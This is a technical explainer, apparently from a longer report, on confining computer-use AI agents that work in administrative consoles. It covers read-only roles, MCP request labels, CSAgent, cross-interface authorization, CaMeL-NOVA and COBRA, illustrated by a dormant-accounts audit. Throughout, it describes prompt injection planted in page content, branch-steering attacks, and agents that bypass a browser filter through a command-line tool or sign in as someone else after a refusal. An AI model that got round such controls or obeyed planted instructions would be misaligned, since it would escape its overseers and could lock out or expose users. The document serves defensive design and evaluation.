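A developer who controls the agent's code can also limit each session. AWS's sample code requests temporary credentials for one hour and attaches ReadOnlyAccess as a session policy. That session can't delete files, even if the underlying role can. AWS can turn temporary credentials into a sign-in link for its web console, so the method works for an agent that uses a browser.

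If the agent takes 15 seconds per account, it will have read 240 of the 400 accounts when the session reaches its one-hour limit and the console shows a sign-in page. The developer's program should then renew the read-only session, because an agent left to solve the problem might look for another way to sign in.

In December 2026, AWS previewed a feature that gives each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials. *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) reports that the feature issues signed tokens that last at most an hour, and certificates that last 12 hours by default but can be set to last as little as one hour. The feature is meant to stop several programs from sharing one role, because a break-in at one of them exposes everything the role can reach.

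Short credential lifetimes help mainly against theft, because a stolen credential soon stops working. They do little against an agent that misuses its own credential, because an hour is more than enough time to suspend 400 accounts.

An agent's identity does not limit its access unless someone narrows its permissions. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* quotes AWS's aim of giving each agent "no more access than the person it's working for", but notes that an agent under a broad role inherits all of that role's permissions, whatever its identity is called.

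### Rules that apply only to agents

A company that can't give an agent its own account might want the server to treat the agent's requests differently from those of the person whose account the agent shares. Cloud providers have begun to offer this, mostly for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to call tools that other programs provide.

In March 2026, AWS described two labels that its own MCP servers add to every request they pass on. A policy can use these labels, for example, to let a developer delete files but refuse the same deletion when the developer's agent requests it through one of those servers. AWS adds the labels itself, so an agent cannot remove or forge them.

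A rule that depends on the label an MCP server adds to requests does not apply to a computer-use agent. The agent's clicks reach AWS as ordinary web console requests, without passing through an MCP server, so they carry no label. AWS acknowledges the same gap for agents that run shell commands and recommends giving them roles with narrow permissions.

Mistakes in such rules can be hard to spot. AWS's March article has a sample rule, `DenyEKSOperationsViaOtherMCP`, which is apparently meant to stop agents from managing Kubernetes clusters through the wrong MCP server. It denies any request whose label is not the right server's. In AWS's policy language, a missing label also counts as "not equal", so the rule would also block people who use no MCP server. The version in the April guide adds a second condition that limits the rule to requests from MCP servers.

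AWS has also changed how agent permissions work. Companies could once deny an action called `aws-mcp:CallReadWriteTool` to keep agents from using tools that make changes, but AWS now states that such rules have no effect and that customers must rewrite them using the new labels. A company that tested its rule only when it was new might not have noticed that it stopped working.

Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* describes a policy that refuses any tool not marked as read-only. The policy treats unmarked tools as able to make changes, so it refuses them too. Google presents this as a way to avoid relying on prompts alone. The policy works only for MCP servers that Google Cloud provides, and it depends on tools being marked correctly.

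One AWS product, WorkSpaces, does apply permissions to clicks. It streams desktops and applications over the internet and can now give agents access to them. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon WorkSpaces AgentAccess MCP Server* lists 17 permissions, including `GetScreenshot`, `LeftClick`, `TypeText` and `Scroll`. An administrator can withhold `LeftClick` from an agent's role, and AWS will refuse the click even if the developer's program would have performed it.

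This makes the removal of input actions more reliable but does not narrow the semantic gap. `LeftClick` covers clicks on both View and Suspend, and a policy cannot refer to a particular button because the only service-specific condition is which group of applications the agent is using. AWS classifies everything except taking screenshots and checking the connection as a write, including scrolling and starting a session, so an agent allowed only the reads could not begin work.

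Some companies would find it useful just to know which actions an agent took. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, shows how to record this for agents that run commands on an engineer's laptop. Coding agents leave identifying details, such as a session number, in the environment of each program they start. Steele's demonstration is designed to pass these details to AWS with the sign-in so that they appear in the activity log. The method relies on agents not hiding their presence, which Steele considers generally true of them. A click in a browser that is already signed in does not start a new program, so it would not leave these details.

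### What the agent sees

A person who signs in with a read-only account usually knows that it is read-only. An agent has to work this out from the page, and consoles show missing permissions in several different ways.

| What appears on the page | What the agent might conclude |
|---|---|
| The Suspend button is missing | This version of the console cannot suspend accounts |
| The button is grey and does not respond | The page is still loading, or the agent must select something first |
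| A form opens, but saving it produces an error | One of the values is invalid |
| A message reports that access is denied | The session is broken and the agent should sign in again |
| A page reports that the account was not found | Someone has deleted the account |
| A table or field is empty | There is no data |

If a form opens normally for a read-only account, an agent may spend many steps filling it in before the server refuses to save it. The agent may then try different values, none of which can work. Some services deliberately return "not found" instead of "forbidden" so that outsiders cannot discover which records exist.

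Even pages meant only for viewing can fail. According to AWS, its ReadOnlyAccess policy lacks some read permissions, and a user who needs one of them gets a message that ends with the refused action and the resource. A page may also collect data from several services. AWS's read-only policy for its disaster-recovery console includes permissions for other services, which AWS considers necessary for full read-only use of the console. With a narrower role, parts of the page may stay blank.

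Blank fields are the most dangerous case for the dormant-accounts audit. Suppose the agent's role cannot read sign-in dates for 30 of the 400 accounts, perhaps because they belong to senior administrators. The details pages open, but the date is blank. The agent could easily conclude that these people have never signed in and add them to its list of 60 dormant accounts. If someone then suspends all 90 accounts, 30 people who may be using theirs every day will be locked out, even though the agent changed nothing and every permission worked as intended.

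### How agents respond to a refusal

In the incidents at Replit and PocketOS and the cases from Anthropic's internal testing, agents continued past an obstacle instead of stopping, which gives some reason for concern. None of these agents was using a read-only console account.

A company can test its own agent on a copy of the console. The test could give the agent a read-only account and include a details page the account is not allowed to open, a page with a blank date, and a session that expires halfway through. Testers would record whether the agent reports each problem, keeps retrying, tries to sign in as someone else, or invents a date.

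A test of an agent with a read-only account has to establish whether the agent's report is reliable and whether the agent looks for other ways to gain access. Because the server already prevents the suspension, only a test of an agent with administrator permissions has to establish that the agent will never press Suspend.

Several changes can make the results better:

- **Clear refusals.** A message such as "audit-agent may not view this date. This restriction is intentional" is much harder to misread than a blank field. Companies that build their own consoles can write such messages. For other consoles, the developer's program can watch the server's responses and tell the model in text when one has status 403.
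- **A separate value for missing access.** The agent's report should distinguish an account with no recorded sign-in from one whose date it could not read. If the form offers only a date or "never", the agent has no correct way to record a refusal.
- **Known answers.** The administrator can create a test account, sign in to it on a known day and check that the date appears correctly in the report. The test account should have the same restrictions as the most protected accounts, since an ordinary one would not reveal that dates are missing for senior administrators.
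- **An independent count.** If payroll records suggest 400 accounts and the agent lists 370, the role may be hiding some of them.

The prompt should also explain how to treat a refusal:

> This account can view users but cannot change them. If the console refuses a request, do not retry it, and do not look for another way or sign in as someone else. Record the user's account as "not readable" and continue. If five in a row are not readable, stop and report the problem.

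This instruction has the same weaknesses as any other, but much less depends on it because it isn't the only protection. If the agent ignores it and tries to reset a password, the server will refuse again.

Refused requests are useful evidence. An agent that is only reading should never try to suspend anyone, so a single refused suspension in the server's log suggests a misclick, a planted instruction or a bad decision. The attempt is easy to spot on `audit-agent`, whereas a suspension by the agent on an administrator's account would look like normal work. AWS recommends setting alarms for unexpected agent actions.

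### When no role fits

The main objection to read-only accounts is that many consoles don't offer a suitable one. Roles are often designed around people's jobs, such as running the email system, and may be much broader than any task an agent would have. Even a large provider has gaps in its roles. Microsoft's list of the least privileged role for each task gives Global Administrator, the company's most powerful role, for changing restrictions on collaboration with outside organisations.

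Some smaller consoles have no roles, so every account can do everything. The company then has to enforce the rule somewhere else, for example by filtering web requests. If the console can export its user table with sign-in dates, an administrator could also give the agent the exported file, so that the agent would not need to sign in.

Other tasks are almost entirely reading but require one kind of change. Suppose a manager has reviewed the list of 60 dormant accounts and the company now wants them suspended. The company could add a second role to the agent's account. Microsoft's *16 new built-in roles—including Global reader—now available in preview* suggests combining Global Reader with a limited role such as Exchange administrator, which manages the company's email. This is much better than making the agent a Global Administrator, but it still lets the agent make many changes to the email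 system when the task may require only one.

Restricting an agent to particular tools can have the same problem. SecurityBrief reports an example in which Google limits a program's account to two tools for BigQuery, its data-analysis service: one that runs read-only queries and one that runs any SQL command. The second tool can modify data, so the restriction limits the program's choice of tools much more than the changes it can make.

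A custom role can be more precise if the console supports limits on individual resources, as AWS does. For the suspensions, the role would permit `accounts.suspend` only for the 60 approved accounts. If the agent clicked Suspend for any other account, the server would reject the request. At worst, the agent could suspend an approved account earlier than planned.

The second step may not need an agent. Once a manager has approved 60 account numbers, a short script can send the 60 suspension requests without using the graphical interface. The agent can keep its read-only account, and only the script needs permission to suspend accounts.

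If the company gives the agent a broader role, it should remove the extra permission afterwards. Temporary credentials make this easier, since a session created for the 60 suspensions can expire the same day. AWS warns that agents that start with read-only access can accumulate write and delete permissions as people add new tasks, and it recommends reviewing their roles every quarter.

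## Covering every route to the same change: CSAgent and cross-interface authorization

Suppose the console has no read-only role, so the dormant-accounts agent has to work in an administrator's session, and a browser filter blocks every suspension request. The same computer may also have the vendor's command-line tool, with the administrator's sign-in saved. The agent could then open a terminal and use the tool to suspend account 417, bypassing the filter.

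Each way of causing a given change is a route. A typical console might have five for suspending an account:

| Interface | How the agent could suspend account 417 |
|---|---|
| Graphical interface | Click Suspend and confirm |
| Command line | Run `accounts suspend 417` |
| API | Send `POST /users/417/suspend` from outside the browser |
| Script | Run `cleanup.py`, which suspends every account on a list |
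| Tool server | Call an MCP tool named `suspend_account` |

The agent at PocketOS deleted a storage volume with a token meant for domain names, a route that nobody had considered. Hiding a route from the agent is not enough to close it. Earlier research on MCP servers found that a script can still call a tool left off the agent's list unless the server also checks each call.

Desktop programs make the problem harder because they may not send web requests that a filter can inspect. They may instead write to a local file, change a database directly or use their own protocol, and no single filter can interpret all of these. A rule that covers every route therefore has to specify the change itself, and whatever enforces the rule has to determine which change each click, command or call would cause.

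### How CSAgent describes an application

CSAgent is a research prototype from Zhejiang University that applies one set of policies to agents using graphical interfaces, command lines and APIs. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats everything an agent can do in an application as a function, whether it is a shell command, a tool call or the use of one particular button.

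Each function has one of three risk levels. A normal function, such as reading the system time, is always allowed to run. A dangerous one, such as resetting the whole system, requires special handling, for example the user's confirmation. Most of the effort goes into conditional functions, such as sending an email, which are safe in some circumstances and harmful in others.

For each conditional function, the policy lists the reasons a user might want it, which Gong and colleagues call intents, and gives separate rules for each. In their example of deleting a file, if the user wants to clean up temporary files, the file must be old and in a temporary folder. If the user wants to remove a particular file, the request must mention it and the file must not be critical to the system.

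If P_f(i) is the set of rules for function f under intent i, and CV holds the current values of everything the rules refer to, then f may run only if

∀ rule ∈ P_f(i): validate(rule, CV) = true

Developers write these policies, or have a language model draft them, before the agent runs. Some earlier systems had a model write the policy during each task. When Gong and colleagues had a model generate policies for the same functions several times, their average similarity was only about 0.76, even at the setting that should make a model's output most repeatable. A policy written in advance is the same for every user, so a developer can review and correct it once.

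### Connecting a button to its function

Command-line tools and APIs usually come with manuals, from which a model can draft a policy. Graphical programs rarely have an equivalent, so CSAgent uses their source code:

1. A language model searches the code for event handlers, the pieces of code that run when someone uses a control. It records the identifiers of the control that each handler belongs to.
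2. A program-analysis tool traces which other code each handler calls.
3. The model uses this information to assess the function's risk, predict users' intents and write the rules.

When the agent later requests a click at certain coordinates, CSAgent captures the tree of elements on the screen, finds the one at that position and uses that element's identifiers to look up the function. This closes much of the semantic gap. If the agent means to click View but gives the coordinates of Suspend, CSAgent checks the policy for suspending an account, regardless of how the model described the click.

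The lookup identifies the kind of button but not necessarily the row. The 25 Suspend buttons on the screen would probably share the same identifiers, so a rule that permits suspending only certain accounts would need another source for the account number. This problem doesn't arise in an audit, because the agent should not press any of the 25.

A bigger obstacle is that CSAgent needs the source code, which a company rarely has for a console it bought from a vendor. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit adoption. They built the graphical part for Android apps and expect the approach to work on websites, though less effectively. The approach would also fail where the screen has no element tree, as in many remote-desktop windows.

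### Matching actions to the user's request

When a user submits a task, CSAgent sends the request to a separate language model, which selects the intents that apply. The selection runs while the agent starts its own work, so it adds little delay. As with Cellmate's choice of policies, instructions planted in a page should not affect it.

The selection can still go wrong. Suppose the policy for `suspend_account` includes an intent called "suspend dormant accounts", whose only rule is that the account has had no sign-in for 90 days. The user asks for a list of dormant accounts, and the model correctly leaves this intent unselected. To catch omissions, CSAgent then compares the wording of the request with the descriptions of the intents and can treat a sufficiently similar one as a match. If it matched "list the dormant accounts" to "suspend dormant accounts", it would let the agent suspend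 any account with no sign-in for 90 days.

An administrator could avoid this by classifying suspension as dangerous, so that it always needs the user's confirmation.

CSAgent runs as a separate service on the operating system, and the program that carries out the agent's actions must submit each one to it for checking first. If an action fails a rule, CSAgent either asks the user or explains the problem to the agent so that it can try something else. The check is structural, but it depends on the program submitting every action, and Gong and colleagues assume that the program works correctly. If the agent runs `cleanup.py`, the program would submit the command that starts the script, but the script could then send its own suspension requests without CSAgent checking them. A policy for such an agent would have to restrict which scripts it can run.

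### CSAgent's test results

Gong and colleagues tested CSAgent on three benchmarks, one for each type of interface. They compared it with an agent that writes and checks a new policy before each action. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Benchmark | Interface | No defence | Policies written during the task | CSAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | API | 47.18% | 4.82% | 1.97% |
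| AgentBench | Command line | Not reported | 1.00% | 0.11% |
| AndroidWorld | Graphical | Not reported | 5.09% | 1.21% |

AgentDojo includes its own prompt injections. For the other two benchmarks, the researchers paired users' requests with actions that did not fit them and counted how many of those actions CSAgent allowed. These pairs test the policies directly, so the results don't depend on whether an attack succeeds against a model.

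The paper's headline claim is that CSAgent blocks 99.36% of attacks. This figure is based on the geometric mean of three attack success rates, 0.64%, which gives very low values more influence than an ordinary average would. The ordinary average is 1.10%, so CSAgent blocked about 98.9% of attacks. For graphical agents alone, it blocked 98.79%. About one attack in 83 therefore succeeded, which is too many for a control meant to exclude an action.

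On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded only in the travel tasks, at a rate of 7.86%. Gong and colleagues attribute these successes to harmful content, which CSAgent does not try to control. On the other two benchmarks, attacks succeeded because the automatically written policies were incomplete. After one round of revision, CSAgent blocked every attack, but the researchers do not report testing the revised policies on new attacks.

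CSAgent's effects on speed and task completion vary just as much between benchmarks. It added 6.83% to the running time on average, but 48.46% on AgentDojo and less than 5% on each of the others. Agents completed 9.33% fewer tasks on average. On AgentDojo, the share of tasks that agents completed while under attack fell from 53.75% to 35.48%, and in its Slack tasks from 64.76% to 18.10%. Many of these tasks rely on information from emails or websites, which the researchers had marked as untrusted, so CSAgent stopped to ask the user. In the test, that counted as the end of the task, although a real user could have approved the action.

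Gong and colleagues also prove that CSAgent never runs an unsafe operation, but for conditional functions they define "safe" as satisfying the policy's rules. The proof therefore shows that CSAgent follows its policies, but those policies could still allow harmful operations. The analysis found 1.93 times as many controls as one existing tool and 4.12 times as many as another, but it is unclear how many it misses because the paper doesn't give the total number of controls in the apps.

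### An inventory of routes

CSAgent starts from an application's functions and writes a policy for each one, so it does not establish whether two functions in different programs cause the same change. In *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) instead start from a change, find the place where it becomes permanent, and trace back every route that leads there.

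For suspensions, that place is the console's account database. The company would list all five routes in the table above, plus others such as the bulk-edit page, and record the enforcement point that each one passes through. A program then checks the list as a graph. If E is the set of enforcement points, every path π from the start of a route to the database must satisfy

V(π) ∩ E ≠ ∅

where V(π) is the set of points along the path. In other words, if the program deletes the enforcement points from the graph, no route should still reach the database. If the command-line tool writes to the database directly, the check fails and the company has to fix that route before the agent can start.

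Next, each route needs a translator, which turns a request into a common description of its effect. Zhu and Wang use ten fields. For a suspension, they might look like this:

```json
{
  "principal": "cleanup-agent",
  "operation": "account.suspend",
  "resource": "accounts/417",
  "recipient": "none",
  "fields": { "notifyUser": false },
  "quantity": 1,
  "purpose": "dormant-account cleanup",
  "dataClass": "internal",
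  "stateKey": "accounts/417",
  "sinkId": "account-database"
}
```

The last two fields identify the record whose current state matters and the place where the change will be stored. The button and the command may have different defaults, such as whether the user receives a notice, so the translator has to fill them in. It rejects the request if a field is missing.

This is already enough for the audit, where the agent has permission to view accounts but not to suspend them. Trying to suspend an account by clicking Suspend, running a command or calling a tool produces the same operation, `account.suspend`, so the same policy blocks all three.

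### Tickets and a final check

The rest of the design matters when an agent is allowed to make some changes. Suppose a manager has approved 60 suspensions, including account 417, and an agent carries them out:

1. The agent presses Suspend for account 417. The system translates the request, finds that the policy allows it, and reads the account's current state. It then issues a ticket tied to this agent, this task, this account and the graphical route.
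2. The page stops responding, so the agent tries to use the ticket with the command-line tool. The system refuses and cancels the ticket, because the command may have other defaults, such as deleting the user's files.
3. The agent makes a new request through the command line. The system checks the full effect of the command and issues a ticket for that route.
4. Before the command takes effect, the owner of account 417 returns from leave and signs in.
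5. A final check beside the database translates the request again and compares the account with the state recorded on the ticket. The account has changed, so the system refuses the suspension.

The last step works only if the company counts a sign-in as a change to the account's state. If nothing has changed, the system uses up the ticket and suspends the account in one indivisible step, so no other change can occur between the two. The database then returns a receipt.

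A missing receipt does not prove that the change failed, because the response could have been lost after the database made the change. The system therefore reports the outcome as indeterminate. If the agent repeats the request by another route, the system recognises the task and request numbers and refuses to make the change twice. A second suspension would be harmless, but a second password reset could disable a password the user had just chosen.

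Zhu and Wang's system also checks combinations of permitted actions. If an agent reads a confidential document through one interface and sends its contents to an outsider through another, the system treats the two steps together as a disclosure, which needs its own permission. It does this by labeling what the agent reads. The test version doesn't track screenshots or the clipboard, which are the usual ways for a computer-use agent to take information from a console.

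### 3,464 traces of a reference model

Zhu and Wang built a reference model with 12 families of effects, such as deleting a document, sending a message and granting access. Each family has a route through each of five interfaces, for a total of 60. They ran 1,732 scenarios through two versions of the surrounding software, producing 3,464 traces, or records of what the system did. The system made the requested change in 960 traces and refused in 2,312. In the other 192, it cancelled a ticket after a change of route and made the change with a new ticket. Every result matched the expected outcome.

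These tests evaluated a reference model, not a deployed agent. No AI model chose the actions, and the researchers wrote both the scenarios and the expected outcomes. Each graphical action entered the system as a structured form with a known handler rather than as a click at coordinates, so a real deployment would still need something like CSAgent's element lookup to identify the button. The perfect score shows that the software follows its specification on these cases. Other researchers cannot repeat the test because Zhu and Wang have kept the software and traces private.

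Testing the design with parts removed is more informative. Checking only the graphical interface gave the correct result in 576 of the 1,732 scenarios (33.3%), and applying one policy to all the interfaces raised this to 1,440 (83.1%). The 292 scenarios that the shared policy still got wrong involved a ticket used on the wrong route (96), a change of state before the final step (96) or a forbidden combination of permitted actions (100). These percentages depend on how many scenarios of each kind the researchers included, so they are not estimates of how often real agents would cause these problems. Zhu and Wang also warn against comparing the percentages with CSAgent's block rates.

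### When the inventory is incomplete

Zhu and Wang prove that an agent cannot get around a refusal by switching to another registered interface. The proofs depend on nine assumptions, the most important being that the inventory matches the real system exactly. If the company leaves the bulk-edit page out of the inventory, the graph check will still pass, because it examines only the routes in the graph. The agent can then suspend 25 accounts at once through that page, which no policy covers.

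The researchers did test some faults in the inventory. They made 24 faulty versions, five of which contained a path around the enforcement point, and the checking program rejected all 24. But the graph showed the extra path in each of those five, and this kind of test can't reveal a route that nobody recorded.

To find missing routes, Zhu and Wang recommend comparing the software's own records of its commands and pages with the receipts from the database. If the database shows a suspension without a matching ticket, some route has bypassed the system. This check reveals a missing route only after an account has been suspended, so a company should run it on a test system before giving an agent access to the real one.

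The other assumptions are also hard to meet. Each translator has to describe the request's real effect, including any defaults. Information about the account's state and the user's permissions has to be current, and the final check has to happen together with the change. The check therefore has to run beside the account database, where usually only the vendor can install it. A vendor willing to do this could probably offer a read-only role with less effort, and that role would be enough for the audit.

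An ordinary command shell doesn't fit the design because no translator can work out the effect of every program an agent might write. Zhu and Wang advise offering a limited set of defined commands instead, or leaving the shell out of the protected system. For the dormant-accounts task, the simplest solution is to give the agent no shell and no saved credentials, which also leaves the company fewer routes to inventory.

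### Google's rule for Workspace

Google is trying to use contracts to reduce the number of routes. *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (Google, 2026), published on 24 November, announced the general release of Google's MCP servers and a command-line tool for Workspace. *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026), published the same day, presented them as part of Google's security controls for agents. From 1 February 2027, agents must use one of these two routes instead of calling Workspace's ordinary APIs.

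The rule appears in a new addendum to Google's API terms. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, quotes the requirement that a tool driven by an AI agent "must use a Google MCP". The addendum also forbids disguising an agent as an ordinary program. If a developer breaks either rule, Google can restrict the tool's access or suspend the developer's account.

Technical enforcement looks partial so far. According to KBY Technologies' *Google Workspace AI Agents*, Google has announced that enforcement will begin on 1 February. But Smith reports that agents will still be able to call the ordinary APIs directly after that date, with a lower limit on the number of calls, even though this breaches the terms. Google also relies at first on developers to tick a box declaring that their software is an agent when they register it. Its MCP servers reject software without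 that registration, but this does not stop an undeclared agent from using the ordinary APIs.

Google has not clearly said whether the rule covers graphical use. KBY Technologies notes that the announcement does not mention tools that drive a browser. The declaration and the limits apply to software that connects through Google's APIs. An agent clicking in a person's signed-in browser does not need to connect that way, so nothing Google has announced would clearly stop it. A ban on all graphical use seems unlikely, because Google itself sells Workspace customers a browser agent, Chrome's auto browse.

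This gap matters because the official servers allow fewer actions than the websites. Smith found that the Gmail server can draft a message but not send it, and that the Drive server cannot share a file or move it to the trash, except for some partner companies. An agent that also has a signed-in browser can click Send or Share on the page.

Google's eight official servers are not read-only either. Google says they inherit the user's permissions and can upload files and schedule meetings, but it promises a confirmation prompt before an agent sends email, changes how a file is shared or makes bulk edits. None of the servers manages user accounts, so an agent auditing a company's Workspace accounts may still have to open the administrative console in a browser.

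## Fixing the plan before the agent sees the screen: CaMeL-NOVA and COBRA

An ordinary computer-use agent reads the page just before it chooses each action, so an instruction planted on the page can influence that choice. One remedy is to have a model choose all the possible actions before the agent opens the console, so that nothing on the screen can add another. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that works this way, CaMeL-NOVA, described in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*.

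### Control flow and data flow

The design goes back to a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to split an agent between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and decides what to do. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but has no tools.

CaMeL, a 2025 system for agents with named tools such as `send_email`, implemented this proposal. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains that the privileged model writes the task as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter then runs the program and calls the quarantined model only to extract values, such as a date from a document.

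An agent's control flow is the sequence of actions it takes and the conditions that select them. Its data flow is the values those actions and conditions use, such as an email address or the position of a button. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) says that an agent has control-flow integrity if it stays within a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can select one of the plan's existing branches but cannot add a new one.

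Control-flow integrity doesn't protect the data. A planned call to `send_email` could still send the message to an address an attacker supplied. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and a policy can block private data from being sent to anyone else.

Such policies work because `send_email` always does the same kind of thing, whereas a click at (1004, 388) might open an account or suspend it. Foerster and colleagues therefore left the policies out of CaMeL-NOVA and tested what a fixed plan can achieve without them.

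### A plan for the user table

CaMeL-NOVA's planner writes the whole program from the user's request, without seeing a screenshot. As it runs, the program can call a separate vision model to describe the screen or give the coordinates of a control. Other functions read the page's text and element tree.

Foerster and colleagues instruct the planner to follow a pattern of observing, verifying and acting. A simplified program for opening the first account might look like this:

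```python
# Observe
page = summarize_screenshot_content("Describe the current page.")

# Verify
on_table = verify_hypothesis(
    observation=page.text,
    hypothesis="The page shows a table of user accounts.")

# Act
if on_table.status == "OK":
    view = find("the View button in the first row")
    if view.start is not None:
        left_single(view.start, "Open the first account")
        details = get_page_text()
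    else:
        mark_fail()
else:
    mark_fail()
```

The function `verify_hypothesis` has a model compare the description of the screen with what the planner expected, and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. If the table is there, `find` returns the position of View and `left_single` clicks on it. The planner never receives these answers, so it has to write every fallback in advance. A full audit would repeat the steps for 25 rows on each of 16 pages, with more branches for slow pages, unexpected dialogs and an expired session.

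This program contains no step that opens a terminal, types a command or sends an email, and the interpreter runs only the program's steps, so no text in the console can make the agent do any of these things. If a display name contains an instruction to suspend the account listed below it, only the models that read the screen receive that instruction. They can return a description, a position or a status, but they cannot change the program.

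The program can still press the wrong button. `left_single` clicks wherever the vision model locates View, and if that is the position of Reset password, the account holder's password stops working. In CaMeL-NOVA, another model checks whether the vision model's stated reasoning fits the description of the control, but that model can also be wrong. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) points out that fixing a program in advance does not determine what its clicks will do. This applies equally whether an attacker misleads the vision model or the model misreads the screen on its own.

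Suspend is a little safer because it needs a second click, and the program above has no step for confirming a dialog. A longer program might have one. The planner's instructions include a routine for dismissing cookie notices, and the published version looks for buttons such as dismiss or OK. If a model mistook the confirmation dialog for a cookie notice, this routine could confirm the suspension.

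The guarantee also covers only one planner at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database. One agent included text from the database in its request to another. The second agent's planner treated that text as part of the user's instructions and added a step that emailed job applicants' data to an outsider. If the audit agent passed its list to another agent that emails managers, that agent's planner could follow an instruction in a display name in the same way. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevent this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents separately.

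Some tasks cannot be planned before the agent sees the screen. If an administrator asks an agent to do whatever is requested in a support inbox, the steps depend on the messages there. The dormant-accounts task is much better suited to advance planning because the agent treats every account the same way.

### OSWorld results

Planning without seeing the screen produces long programs. CaMeL-NOVA's plans averaged 41.1 tool calls, 39.7 branches and 213 lines of code. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, where agents use named tools, averaged 4.9 calls, 3.7 branches and 52 lines. About half of the steps in a CaMeL-NOVA plan were fallbacks that did not run.

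The fallbacks helped the small vision model UI-TARS-1.5-7B complete more tasks. It succeeded on 35 of 60 tasks within three tries when the planner followed the observe, verify and act pattern, and on 11 when the planner had a generic prompt and no `verify_hypothesis`.

Foerster and colleagues first ran three agents without protection on the original OSWorld benchmark of desktop tasks, allowing each one try per task and at most 15 steps. They then used each agent's model as CaMeL-NOVA's vision model on the tasks that agent had solved.

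| Vision model | Solved without protection | Solved again in one try | Within three tries | Within five tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 | 35 | 39 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 | 37 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 | 57 | 62 |

The paper's claim that CaMeL-NOVA retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance comes from the last figure, 62 of 109. With one try, it retained 28%.

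The five-try result is a pass@5 score. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k independent tries succeeds. If each try at a task succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent that succeeds one time in four would score 76% at pass@5. Foerster and colleagues describe the measure as an upper bound that assumes someone can pick out the successful try. A benchmark can do this because it has the correct answer, but an administrator with five different lists of dormant accounts would not know which to trust.

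Pass@k also doesn't measure the effects of failed tries. OSWorld starts each try on a fresh machine, but a real console keeps every change, so the agent could mistakenly reset someone's password on each extra try. The one-try result is therefore more relevant for an agent in a live console.

The reported gain of up to 19% for small models should be read with similar care. UI-TARS scored 24.4% with one try and no protection, while the protected version scored 29.0% with three tries. The 19% is a relative gain, equal to 4.6 percentage points. Both scores include 30 tasks that the benchmark counts as successes by default. Of the other 339 tasks, the protected agent solved 51 in one try, fewer than the 60 that UI-TARS solved without protection.

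Better planners could raise these numbers. On 17 tasks, GPT-5's plans solved 12 within five tries, while plans from the two weakest of the nine planners solved four each. The vision model mattered much less. On the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved alone, each of the three vision models solved 39 to 41 within five tries.

Agents without protection have also improved. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% with a limit of 100 steps. The unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 37.7% in Foerster and colleagues' test, so retaining 57% of its performance was a lower standard than retaining 57% of a current agent's would be. The tests also give little evidence about long jobs like those in *OSWorld 2.0*.

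### Branch steering

An attacker who cannot add a step to the plan may still influence which steps run. In branch steering, false visual evidence makes the program take a branch that the plan allows but that is wrong for the situation.

Suppose the company asks an agent to suspend dormant accounts as well as list them. The program then contains a branch that presses Suspend if the last sign-in was more than 90 days ago. If something on the page makes the vision model output an old date for account 418, the program suspends someone who signed in yesterday. The agent has followed its plan exactly, so control-flow integrity is intact. In the read-only audit, the same false date would put the wrong person on the list.

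Foerster and colleagues demonstrated two such attacks, both using material in advertisements. One led the agent to a website the attacker controlled. The other made the vision model choose a different link from the one the task required.

The possible harm depends on what the plan contains. One false answer can be enough to redirect the agent or waste a run. An attacker could cause a bank transfer only if the plan already submits one, and would have to falsify at least two answers consistently. Stealing data would require a plan that includes steps for both reading and sending. The dormant-accounts plan has no steps that send or submit anything, so its main weakness is a misdirected click on a button that acts immediately.

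Two defences stop the run when they detect a mismatch. In the first, page-structure comparison, a model checks the vision model's answer against the page's element tree. In testing, this defence caught 6 of 10 attacks but also stopped 4 of 17 harmless tasks. In the second, an independent model examines the screenshot and the vision model's answer. This defence caught 5 of 10 attacks and stopped 3 of the 17 harmless tasks. The two tests used different attacks, so the results do not show which defence is better.

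Neither defence is reliable enough to exclude an action. Each stopped three of the eight harmless tasks in a browser, where most consoles run, usually because it misclassified a genuine cookie notice as fake. The attack that changed the chosen link got past both. CaMeL-NOVA alone used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, and adding the second model raised this to 6.57 times.

### COBRA's limits for each branch

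COBRA, which several of the same researchers presented in October 2026, keeps the fixed plan but limits what each branch can do. Zingrillo and colleagues describe the process as follows:

1. The planner writes a branching program from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved.
2. Ordinary code extracts the program's actions and branches.
3. The planner sets limits for each branch, such as the web requests it can cause, the tools it can call and the values it can send. It still has not seen the screen.
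4. The interpreter runs the program. The vision model must give each answer in a declared format, such as a date, or report that the information is not visible.
5. When the program enters a branch, COBRA activates that branch's limits together with those of any branches around it. When the program leaves the branch, its permissions expire.
6. Two proxies check every web request and every call to an MCP tool against the active limits.

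In the dormant-accounts task, every branch would permit only `ListAccounts` and `ViewAccount`. If a planned click landed on Reset password instead of View, the web proxy, which is based on Cellmate's filter, would block the reset.

As with Cellmate, this depends on an approved sitemap for the console. Without one, COBRA checks only the host, so it would not block the reset.

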